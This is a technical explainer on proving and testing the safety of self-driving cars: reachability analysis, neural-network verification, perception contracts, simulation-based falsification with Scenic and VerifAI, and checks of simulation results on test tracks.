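*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* makes these arguments with pen and paper. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a machine-checked proof for motion along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement. The researchers also converted the verified model into Python code, using steps that preserve the proof, so that they could compare simulated cars with the model.

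### Reachability analysis

RSS prescribes a response to each kind of danger. Reachability analysis instead computes every position that another road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on speed, acceleration and braking. Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 6 and 11 metres further on. After two seconds it will be between just over 6 metres further on, if it has braked to a stop, and 24 metres. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres of their starting point after one second and within 6 metres after two.

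The planner looks for a path that, at each moment, stays outside all these regions for that moment. Within a few seconds the regions cover most of a busy street, so no long path would pass the check. The planner therefore verifies a short stretch of path followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop. While the car drives that stretch, the planner searches for the next one, which must also have a safe stop. If the planner finds none in time, the car carries out the stop already verified.

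*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the general form of this idea, a control invariant set. This is a set of safe states from which the car has at least one action that keeps it inside the set. A car that starts in the set and always picks such an action stays safe indefinitely.

Engineers can shrink the regions that other road users could occupy by assuming that people obey traffic law, such as that oncoming cars keep to their own side. The proof then no longer covers a driver who crosses the line. It also needs an assumption about hidden road users, such as that a pedestrian may be standing behind every parked van. A wet-floor sign is easier to handle because its region is just the spot where it stands, but the planner can avoid it only if the perception system has detected it.

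### Why proofs stop at the camera

These proofs start from a list of objects with positions and speeds. A neural network produces that list from camera images, and no equation specifies which pixel values represent a sign. Neural-network verification tries to prove that the network's output has a certain property for every input in a stated set. The most common property to check is local robustness. If the network labels one picture "cone", the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture whose pixels differ from the first by no more than a small amount.

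A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, so a program can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds those two results. The total is always twice the first input, so its true range is −2 to 2, but treating the sum and difference as independent gives −4 to 4.

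A range that is too wide never causes the verifier to miss a violation, but it may be too wide to prove anything, and the excess grows with each layer. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN therefore express each bound as a linear function of the original inputs, which preserves the connection between the sum and the difference. If the bound is still inconclusive, the verifier splits the set of inputs into smaller boxes and checks each one. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time on one graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the size of the network, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin find that memory is the limit in practice.

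Tools for verifying neural networks are tested in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. Eleven teams entered the next round, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Outside the competition, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports completed proofs on some of the larger image classifiers.

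| Network | Size | Inputs covered | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a classifier of everyday photographs | 138 million parameters | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | Competition task | Ladner and colleagues |
| Classifiers of small photographs | 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters | Small pixel changes | Some properties proved | *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* |
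| Classifier of 32 × 32-pixel images in 100 classes | 21 layers | Small pixel changes | One complete proof reported | Vorobyov and Ilyushin |
| German traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Pixel changes in five sizes | Competition task | Ladner and colleagues |
| Reduced version of the object detector YOLO | 52 × 52-pixel images | Limited pixel changes | Competition task | Ladner and colleagues |

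The tools attempt the competition tasks but have not necessarily solved them. The YOLO task is the closest to obstacle detection. The verifier must prove that, under every permitted change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Another task, on recognising indoor objects, allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre.

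Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, argue that the harder problem is describing realistic disturbances, not computing the bounds. A range of pixel changes wide enough to turn day into night also contains countless images that no camera could take. They instead rendered two pictures from the same spot in the driving simulator CARLA, one clear and one in fog, for example, and blended them:

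x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues applied this to four small end-to-end networks, the largest with about 102,000 artificial neurons, that only had to keep a car in its lane at 20 miles an hour. For fog, night and low sun, the researchers bounded the average steering error over a whole route and compared it with the error that would take the car out of its lane.

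On a simulated highway, the verdicts matched the simulated drives, although the researchers had used highway laps to set the limit. On an urban road, a network trained only in clear weather had a calculated error of 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at an intermediate fog strength (s = 0.41). Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure between the test cases. The car did leave its lane on every foggy lap, but those laps were in full fog, where the calculated error was within the limit, so the result at s = 0.41 cannot explain them. Averaging may have hidden the error in full fog, since a drift to the left on one bend can cancel a drift to the right on the next. The researchers leave drives at intermediate fog strengths to future work.

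In a competition task described by Ladner and colleagues, a verifier checks a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in an image. A second network generates the images, each showing a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier checks whether the estimate is roughly correct for every image generated within a small range of settings, so any proof covers only images the second network can generate.

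An engineer could build a similar set for wet-floor signs by rendering one at many distances and angles. But nobody appears to have a formal description of "every image containing an unfamiliar object", and without one, a verifier has no set of inputs to check. Proving local robustness does not solve this problem, because if a network mistakes a sign for empty road, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on every similar image.

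### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign treat the perception network as a black box. They measure how far its outputs differ from the true values, then prove that the rest of the system stays safe for any error within that range. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a speedometer that is wrong by at most 5 miles an hour. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 below the limit. Similarly, if perception never overestimates the distance to an obstacle by more than 5 metres, a car that needs 85 metres to stop can brake when the reported distance is 90.

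A perception contract is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted reports. It must meet two conditions. Conformance means that, under the chosen range of weather and light, every report the real perception system makes in state x is in M(x). Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever report in M(x) its controller receives. The researchers prove correctness mathematically, but they can only estimate conformance from samples.

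The most detailed case study concerns a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They used reachability analysis to compute every position the aircraft could reach if its perception stayed within the contract. Whenever some of those positions fell outside the permitted approach path, their algorithm removed the lighting conditions with the largest perception errors and repeated the analysis. After 12 rounds, it found a set of lighting conditions in which the landing was provably safe, as long as perception stayed within the contract.

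Perception conformed in 92.4 per cent of samples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

where p̂ is the measured share and n the number of samples. For the 40,000 samples in the study and δ = 0.001, p is at least 91.5 per cent, provided that future flights resemble the samples.

All 30 simulated landings in the approved conditions succeeded, while 8 of 10 in the rejected conditions failed. The method also revealed that glare at some sun angles hid the runway markings even when the ambient light was close to normal. But about 410 of the 30,000 observations in the successful landings fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The proof assumes that none do, so it cannot by itself explain why those landings were safe.

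Miao and colleagues apply contracts to driving and add a probabilistic element. A car on the road has access to the output of its perception system but not to the true state, so they use the contract in reverse. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, takes each perception output and generates a set of states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one.

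The researchers tested this in CARLA on a car that had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With real detectors, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. The researchers had chosen extreme weather, so these figures do not measure how often such systems fail in service. The correction prevented the failure in 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios and lengthened journeys by an average of 2.8 per cent.

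The proof assumes that the generated set contains the true state, but this was false in the 12 scenarios that the correction did not rescue. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, but only 6 with another.

Li and colleagues describe a related method, by Păsăreanu and others, that works backward from the safety requirement. It uses a probabilistic model of the system to derive the weakest assumption about perception that would satisfy the requirement. This assumption does not depend on any particular network, so it can serve as a target for several.

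These contracts limit errors in quantities such as distance and heading. If perception misses a wet-floor sign altogether, it reports no distance for the sign, so there is no distance error to limit. A contract for missed objects would have to state that perception reports every obstacle above a certain size within a certain range.

### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only while conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples. A stronger objection is that in an open world, where new kinds of things keep appearing, no amount of sampling can close the gap between the samples and conditions in service.

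Engineers can measure a detector's random error on familiar objects by repeating the test, but they can't measure its error on objects outside its training in the same way. To be cautious around an unfamiliar object, the software must first detect that it is unfamiliar. It usually does this by comparing the network's internal description of the scene with descriptions from training. If the descriptions of a wet-floor sign and a patch of wet road are almost the same, no later comparison can separate them, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the descriptions will preserve every difference that matters. Prediction has the same weakness, because a speed limit assumed for pedestrians may no longer hold when a new type of electric scooter goes on sale. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who works with Mitra on aircraft landing, told Quanta Magazine that most errors come from "things that we think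 we know".

The reply is that although every guarantee is conditional, the conditions show what to test. Nobody can test whether a car is safe around all unknown objects, so the stopping-distance proof uses a narrower question: whether the perception system reports every solid object above a given height at 85 metres. A test team can put signs, mattresses and tyres on a track and count how many the system misses. In the cruise-control study, for example, the researchers traced the 12 failures to one false premise and now propose looking for a better way to build the set of possible states.

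Researchers can also replace a premise with one that is easier to justify. They cannot realistically prove that a neural network recognises every obstacle, but they can use physics to partly justify the premise that every solid object of a given size returns a lidar pulse. Perception Simplex relies on a premise like the second one. It backs up a learned detector with a simpler one whose limits engineers can analyse.

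The reply gives a convincing reason to write proofs, but it does not remove the objection. Failing to detect one object, such as a mattress, would refute the premise, but detecting them all would support it without proving it, because the track contains only objects that somebody thought of.

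## Searching simulations for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a counterexample, a situation in which the system violates its specification. In a simulator, the search program can try thousands of scenarios a day, compared with only a few on a test track, and use each result to decide what to try next.

An engineer first describes a family of scenes, such as every closed lane with cones between 2 and 12 metres apart. The search program picks one scene from the family, and the simulator runs the drive with the driving software in control. A monitor then computes the robustness value, which is negative if the drive violates the specification. The search program uses that value to pick another scene likely to score lower. These steps repeat until a value falls below zero or time runs out.

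The specification applies to the whole drive, so nobody has to define what a cone looks like. *VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source toolkit built on this principle. The simulator also has the true position of every cone, so the monitor records a collision even if the perception system missed the cone.

### Describing a family of scenes

Scenic is a programming language for describing such families. According to *Scenic* (2020), a program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the road users in them. A simplified program for a lane closed by three cones might read:

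```
param SPEED = VerifaiRange(7, 20)    # approach speed, m/s
param GAP = VerifaiRange(2, 12)      # distance between cones, m
param SUN = VerifaiRange(-10, 60)    # height of the sun, degrees

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
cone1 = new Cone on lane.centerline
cone2 = new Cone ahead of cone1 by globalParameters.GAP
cone3 = new Cone ahead of cone2 by globalParameters.GAP
ego = new Car behind cone1 by 60, with speed globalParameters.SPEED
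```

"Ego" is the car under test, which starts 60 metres before the first cone. A negative sun height means the sun has set. A full program would also name the simulator and the map, and pass the sun's height to the software that draws the images.

The engineer can add constraints, such as a minimum distance from the nearest junction. A hard constraint must hold in every scene, while a soft one need hold only with a given probability. Scenic also rejects physically impossible scenes, such as those with overlapping objects.

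Scenic programs originally fixed the probability of every scene in advance, so a search could not favour scenes in which the tested system performed badly. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) added parameters whose values an outside search program supplies. The three "VerifaiRange" lines define such parameters.

Three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 combinations. At 20 seconds a run, a computer could try them all in under six hours. Ten parameters with ten values each would give 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 6,000 years.

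### Choosing the next scene

Suppose the specification requires the car to stay more than 0.5 metres from every cone. The table shows three runs with invented numbers.

| Run | Approach speed | Cone spacing | Sun height | Closest distance to a cone | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m/s | 3 m | 40° | 1.6 m | 1.1 |
| 2 | 16 m/s | 3 m | 10° | 0.9 m | 0.4 |
| 3 | 18 m/s | 8 m | 4° | 0.3 m | −0.2 |

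The search program picks the first scene at random. The second scene has a higher speed and a lower sun, and the value drops, so the program raises the speed and lowers the sun further, and also widens the cone spacing. The third run violates the specification, and the search stops without showing which change was responsible. To find out, an engineer could repeat run 3 with the sun back at 40°, then with the cones back at 3 metres.

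Search methods differ in how they choose the next scene. Random sampling does not use earlier results. If one scene in 100 leads to a failure, random sampling takes 100 runs on average to find a failure, and about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Random draws also leave gaps in the range of scenes tested, so VerifAI offers Halton sequences, which spread the scenes more evenly but do not use earlier results either.

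Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the runs so far. For each untried scene, the model predicts a robustness value and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search program then runs a scene with a low prediction or a high uncertainty. The method suits slow simulators because it needs few runs, but the model becomes hard to fit when there are many parameters.

Cross-entropy sampling runs a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest values and shifts the probability distribution towards them. If most of the worst ten scenes in a batch of 100 have a low sun, most scenes in the next batch will have one too. Fremont and colleagues tried this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. At first, 10 per cent of the simulated runs started between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway. After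 about 1,200 runs, the sampler gave that stretch a probability of about 79 per cent. The markings disappear at about 1,450 metres, where another runway crosses.

A search that concentrates on one failure can miss others elsewhere. Multi-armed bandit sampling is designed to avoid this by treating regions of the scene family like slot machines with unknown payouts. It returns to regions that have produced failures but keeps sampling those it has tested less.

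### Cones ahead of a broken-down car

VerifAI's best-known driving example resembles the closed-lane problem. A broken-down car blocks a lane behind three traffic cones. The car under test follows the lane markings while a neural network estimates the distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 metres, the car changes lane. The specification requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot the new lane.

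Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues let the search vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* sets the search to 20 runs of about 16 simulated seconds each, or just over five minutes of driving in total.

In the published counterexample, the network detected an orange car behind the cones instead of the cones. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network estimated a distance of 14.5 metres when the true distance was 30. The estimate was just below the 15-metre trigger, so the car began to change lane far too early, completed only part of the manoeuvre and crashed.

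Few engineers would have thought to test an orange car behind orange cones. The search found this case only because someone had included the car's colour among the parameters. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues say that active sampling, which learns from earlier runs, finds such scenes efficiently, but they don't report how many violations it found or how it compared with random sampling.

### The IEEE AV Test Challenge

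Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, applied the tools to Apollo 6.0, a complete open-source driving system. They wrote Scenic programs for ten situations from a report by the US road-safety regulator, then searched each situation for 30 minutes with a Halton sequence and 30 minutes with a bandit sampler. Each search allowed 51 to 76 simulated drives.

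The monitor checked four rules. Apollo had to stay at least 5 metres from other road users, measured between centres, and at least two seconds from coming that close. It also had to move at least 11 metres from its starting point and stay, on average, within half a metre of the centre of its lane. The table shows how often it broke the distance rule in five of the situations.

| Situation | Halton sequence | Bandit sampler |
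|---|---|---|
| Parallel parking between cars | 51 of 51 | 52 of 52 |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 30 of 76 | 47 of 53 |
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 54 of 61 | 50 of 60 |
| Left turn while a pedestrian crosses | 5 of 60 | 0 of 58 |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 0 of 61 | 0 of 58 |

Across all ten situations, Apollo broke the distance rule in 43 per cent of the Halton drives and 49 per cent of the bandit drives. The bandit sampler was much better at finding failures with the straying car, but it missed those in the left turn. The sampler also left larger gaps than the Halton sequence in every situation where the researchers measured coverage. They suspect that it ran too few drives in 30 minutes to learn from.

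Many of these violations were probably harmless. Two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide have centres 3.5 metres apart, so driving past another car breaks the distance rule. Parking between two others almost always breaks it, too. The progress rule partly served to detect drives in which Apollo and the simulator failed to communicate.

Examining the drives produced more useful findings. Apollo got stuck at stop signs, stopped far beyond the line at junctions and sometimes hit the car in front. It also ignored pedestrians shown on its own display. Its perception system had apparently detected them, so the fault seems to be in how Apollo responded.

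### Reinforcement learning and adaptive stress testing

Samplers usually choose a scene's settings before the drive begins, but reinforcement learning can control another road user throughout the drive. A program called an agent chooses the road user's action at each moment and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Over many drives, it learns which actions lead to higher rewards.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy sampling in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (AAMAS 2026). Their agent controlled the steering and acceleration of a car driving ahead of several others. It succeeded if it caused a collision among the cars behind while staying safe itself. Those cars used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, and a standard lane-changing model.

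The researchers tested a single-lane line of cars, called a platoon, and a multi-lane highway. They repeated each experiment four times with 1,000 samples.

| Scenario and measure | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon: average counterexamples | 528 | 104 |
| Platoon: time per simulation | 3.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Multi-lane: average counterexamples | 118 | 155 |
| Multi-lane: time per simulation | 2.2 s | 7.2 s |

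Reinforcement learning found more failures than cross-entropy on the multi-lane highway, but each simulation took over three times as long. This works out to one failure every 47 seconds, compared with one every 19 seconds for cross-entropy. The researchers also describe reinforcement learning's counterexamples as more realistic because they differed less from normal driving. The averages support this, but they varied so much between repetitions that four is too few to confirm it. The results on coverage were mixed.

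Adaptive stress testing uses similar methods to look for the most likely failure instead of any failure. At each moment, the search selects a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden step, and is penalized more for less likely disturbances. The penalty is based on the logarithm of the probability because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a car enters a closed lane if five independent sensor errors occur, each with a probability of 0.1, or if a gust blows over one cone, with a probability of 0.001. The five errors together have a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The gust is 100 times as likely, so the search should select it.

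Koren and colleagues applied the method to automated vehicles in 2018. Chang, Vargas and colleagues cite that work, but during the drive they reward their agent for moving forward and for speed rather than for choosing likely actions. Their counterexamples therefore show that a collision can happen, but not how likely it is.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

A search that favours failures exaggerates how common they are. Rare-event simulation corrects for this, so that the same runs can also yield a failure rate. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each run the weight

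w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one lane closure in 1,000 has unlit cones at night. Engineers make these half of their 1,000 simulations. Each dark scene then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary scene a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998. If the car fails in 100 of the 500 dark scenes and none of the ordinary ones, the estimate is

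(100 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 1,000 = 0.0002

or one failure in 5,000 closures. Sampling scenes at their real frequencies would need about 500,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

The estimate can look more precise than it is. A single failure among the ordinary scenes would raise it elevenfold, from 0.0002 to about 0.0022. Even with no failures in 500 ordinary scenes, the failure rate in those scenes could be as high as 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling is efficient only for failures that the engineers already know how to make frequent. The engineers must also know how often each kind of scene really occurs. If one closure in 100 has unlit cones, the true rate is ten times higher, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

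Reinforcement learning can help find scenes worth sampling more often, but failures are rare, so an agent may drive for a long time without a reward to learn from. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) also identifies sparse rewards as a weakness of the method. It cites dense reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on the moments that matter for safety, as a way to expose failures.

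### Scenes written by language models

Writing Scenic programs by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models to write them. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes ChatScene, a system in which GPT-4 turns written descriptions of dangerous situations into programs for the CARLA simulator. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes on this kind of task. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) gives the model reference material and revises the scene repeatedly, and *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) extends the Scenic language.

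Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write scenes for the *ScenicRules* benchmark from collision reports that companies testing automated vehicles had filed in California. The model received a one-paragraph summary of each collision, an outline of Scenic's syntax and a few examples. It took about 30 seconds to write each program, which typically needed only minor corrections by a person. The benchmark contains 27 of these near-accident scenarios, plus 200 common ones that a conventional program assembled from a list of manoeuvres.

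The researchers searched each scenario with 30 runs of a bandit sampler. They tested two simple driving agents, one that followed a given path by fixed rules and one trained with reinforcement learning. To measure failure, they ranked up to 19 rules by priority. Breaking a rule adds 2^m to an error value, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. If every rule has its own rank, breaking the top rule adds more to the error than breaking all the others together.

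Between 77 and 99 per cent of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the agent and the type of scenario, but the rules include minor ones, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. The error value, scaled from 0 to 1, is more informative. By this measure, scenarios based on real collisions were not always harder than common ones. In scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based agent's average error rose from 0.13 in common scenarios to 0.47 in those from collision reports, and the learned agent's rose from 0.13 to 0.25. In scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, the learned agent averaged a lower error in the collision-report scenarios (0.11) than in the common ones (0.16).

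A program can run without errors and still show a different event from the one in the report, so a person has to compare the two. Collision reports also cover only events that have already happened. A language model could suggest a wet-floor sign without a report, because people have written about such signs, but it would be less likely to suggest something that nobody has described. Someone would still have to supply a realistic 3D model of the sign.

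### From counterexample to repair

In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues simulated about 4,000 runs of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, randomly varying the time of day, weather and starting position. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9 per cent.

To find the faulty component, the researchers repeated the failed runs but gave the steering controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft then met the specification every time, so the network was responsible for all the failures. The results also varied strangely on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which appeared in the image shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the variation disappeared.

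They then retrained the network on new simulated images, always using the same number as in the original training set.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton sequence) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

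The new images came from the same family of scenes as the test, so part of the gain may only reflect training on similar images. The network retrained with extra scenes from the crossing did better there, but worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

A further experiment shows more clearly the danger of training only on the failures found. The researchers took the network that succeeded in 82 per cent of runs and added 20 per cent more images to its training data. Its success rate rose to 85 per cent when the new images came from the whole range of scenes, but fell to 73 per cent when they came only from the runway crossing. *Scenic* (2018) describes one way to reduce this risk, which is to widen a single failure into a broader family of scenes before retraining.

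Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, measured the effect of adding failures to the training set of a car detector. The detector was first trained on 1,500 artificial road images, and its precision and recall were both above 98 per cent on ordinary test images. A random search through the same image generator found many images that the detector got wrong, known as counterexamples. On a set of these, its precision was 62 per cent and its recall 74 per cent. Adding 750 other counterexamples to the training set raised these figures to 76 and 87 per cent. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing images, a common way to enlarge a training set, raised them only to 69 and 81 per cent.

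The researchers then repeated the cycle. Finding enough new counterexamples took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. They regard this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance. But all four networks from the third round did worse on the first round's failures than the best network from the second, so retraining had partly undone an earlier repair. A retest needs to include old counterexamples as well as new ones and ordinary scenes.

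Instead of retraining, engineers in the cones example could redesign the controller so that it no longer relies on a single distance estimate. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues acknowledge that retraining cannot eliminate every counterexample, and propose using the remaining ones to build runtime monitors, software that checks the system while it drives.

### What a search can miss

A search can find no failures even when some exist within the family of scenes it covers. Apollo broke none of the four rules in 119 drives in which an oncoming car turned left across its path. If these drives had been independent random samples, they would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would require about 3 million drives without a failure.

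The search provides no evidence about anything outside the family. The program for the closed lane varies speed, spacing and sunlight, but its objects are always three cones, so the search never tests a wet-floor sign. Likewise, the growing difficulty that Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues measured applies only to their generator, which had 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, ranks uncertainty about which objects are present as the hardest kind to model, above uncertainty about their behavior or parameter values.

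An engineer can partly avoid this limit by describing obstacles by their properties instead of their names. A program could place a box of random height, width and colour in the lane, and some would be about the size and colour of a wet-floor sign. These tests could reveal that perception misses small yellow objects. But a folding sign has sloping panels that reflect lidar differently from an upright box, and the program will only generate slopes if the engineer thinks to include them.

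Searches can also produce failures that no driver could have avoided. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour needs about 85 metres to stop, so it will hit a mattress that drops 40 metres ahead if the lanes on both sides are full. The TaxiNet researchers prevented this problem by choosing starting positions from which the aircraft could always reach the centre line in time. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues had a related problem when pedestrians walked up to the car. Their rules favoured swerving to keep a distance, but most people preferred the car to continue as it was because the pedestrians had caused the violation.

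A filter meant to discard unavoidable failures can also discard avoidable ones. If it removes every scene in which the car has too little room to stop, it will also remove those in which the car was going too fast for the visibility. Engineers therefore have to check whether an earlier decision could have prevented the collision.

Other counterexamples depend on flaws in the simulation. In the TaxiNet study, the simulator seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent. A network might also fail because of an artificial-looking shadow that no real camera would record. Before spending money on a repair, engineers can repeat selected cases with a real car, as Seshia and colleagues did with seven cases chosen from 1,294 simulations.

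## Checking simulation results on test tracks and against recorded driving

A simulated test can mislead engineers in two ways. If the simulator is easier than the road, the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, which creates false confidence. If a flaw in the simulator disrupts the driving software, the car fails a test it would pass in reality, which is a false alarm. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of such differences and recommends counting the two errors separately, because false confidence leaves real failures undetected while false alarms mainly waste effort.

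### Seven simulated cases on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran the same scenes in a simulator and on a track. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid with a lidar and three cameras, running the Apollo 3.5 driving software. The track was part of GoMentum Station, a California test site that the team had scanned to build a copy in the simulator.

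In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The search varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The specification required more than 2.5 metres between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the rule required little clearance in front of the car but over a metre at its sides.

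About 2 per cent of the 1,294 simulated drives broke the rule. The researchers plotted the robustness values and chose seven cases: two failures, three marginal passes that lay close to failures on the plot, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They left out a group of failures with long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment had no suitable automatic trigger, so a person started the motor when a countdown ended.

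| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal pass | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clear pass | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulation in 62.5 per cent of runs for simulated failures and 93.3 per cent for simulated passes. In one run, the car hit the dummy. The samples are small. Even if the eight runs for simulated failures were independent, the true share that match could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent.

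The 93.3 per cent also leaves room for many missed failures, because passes were much more common than failures in simulation. If the same shares applied to all 1,294 simulations, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would fail on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes. The figure of 85 is probably too high, since most of the passing runs tested on the track came from marginal cases. Still, a team that takes only simulated failures to the track could miss most of the real ones.

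Only one case that passed in simulation failed on the track. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy there, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One of the clear passes had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 metres, but never failed on the track. The failed case's robustness value did not indicate a risk of failure, but its closeness to other failures on the plot did.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the differences. GPS errors shifted the car's starting point, and the person at the trigger could be early or late. The simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, the simulated images were artificial, and Apollo ran on different computers.

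To remove the effect of the trigger, the researchers measured how the dummy had moved in four track runs and used those measurements to simulate each run five more times. They compared the drives by their largest mismatch in space or time, on a scale where 1 means a metre off at one point or a second late throughout. The simulations differed from the real drives by 5 to 11 and from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. The simulator gave identical results for identical inputs, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

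Recordings from the track also suggested why the six unsafe runs failed. In four, Apollo's planner alternated between giving way and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, perception had lost the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. The researchers do not diagnose the simulated failures in the same way, so a run that failed both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons.

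### A larger comparison with a model car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small indoor car with a simulated copy over 126 drives. The researchers tested a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar and an end-to-end network that steered from camera images. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software inserts simulated objects into its sensor data.

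Both systems passed every run on an easy layout. The results differed when one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it, and when the camera network drove in a room it had not seen in training.

| Test | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
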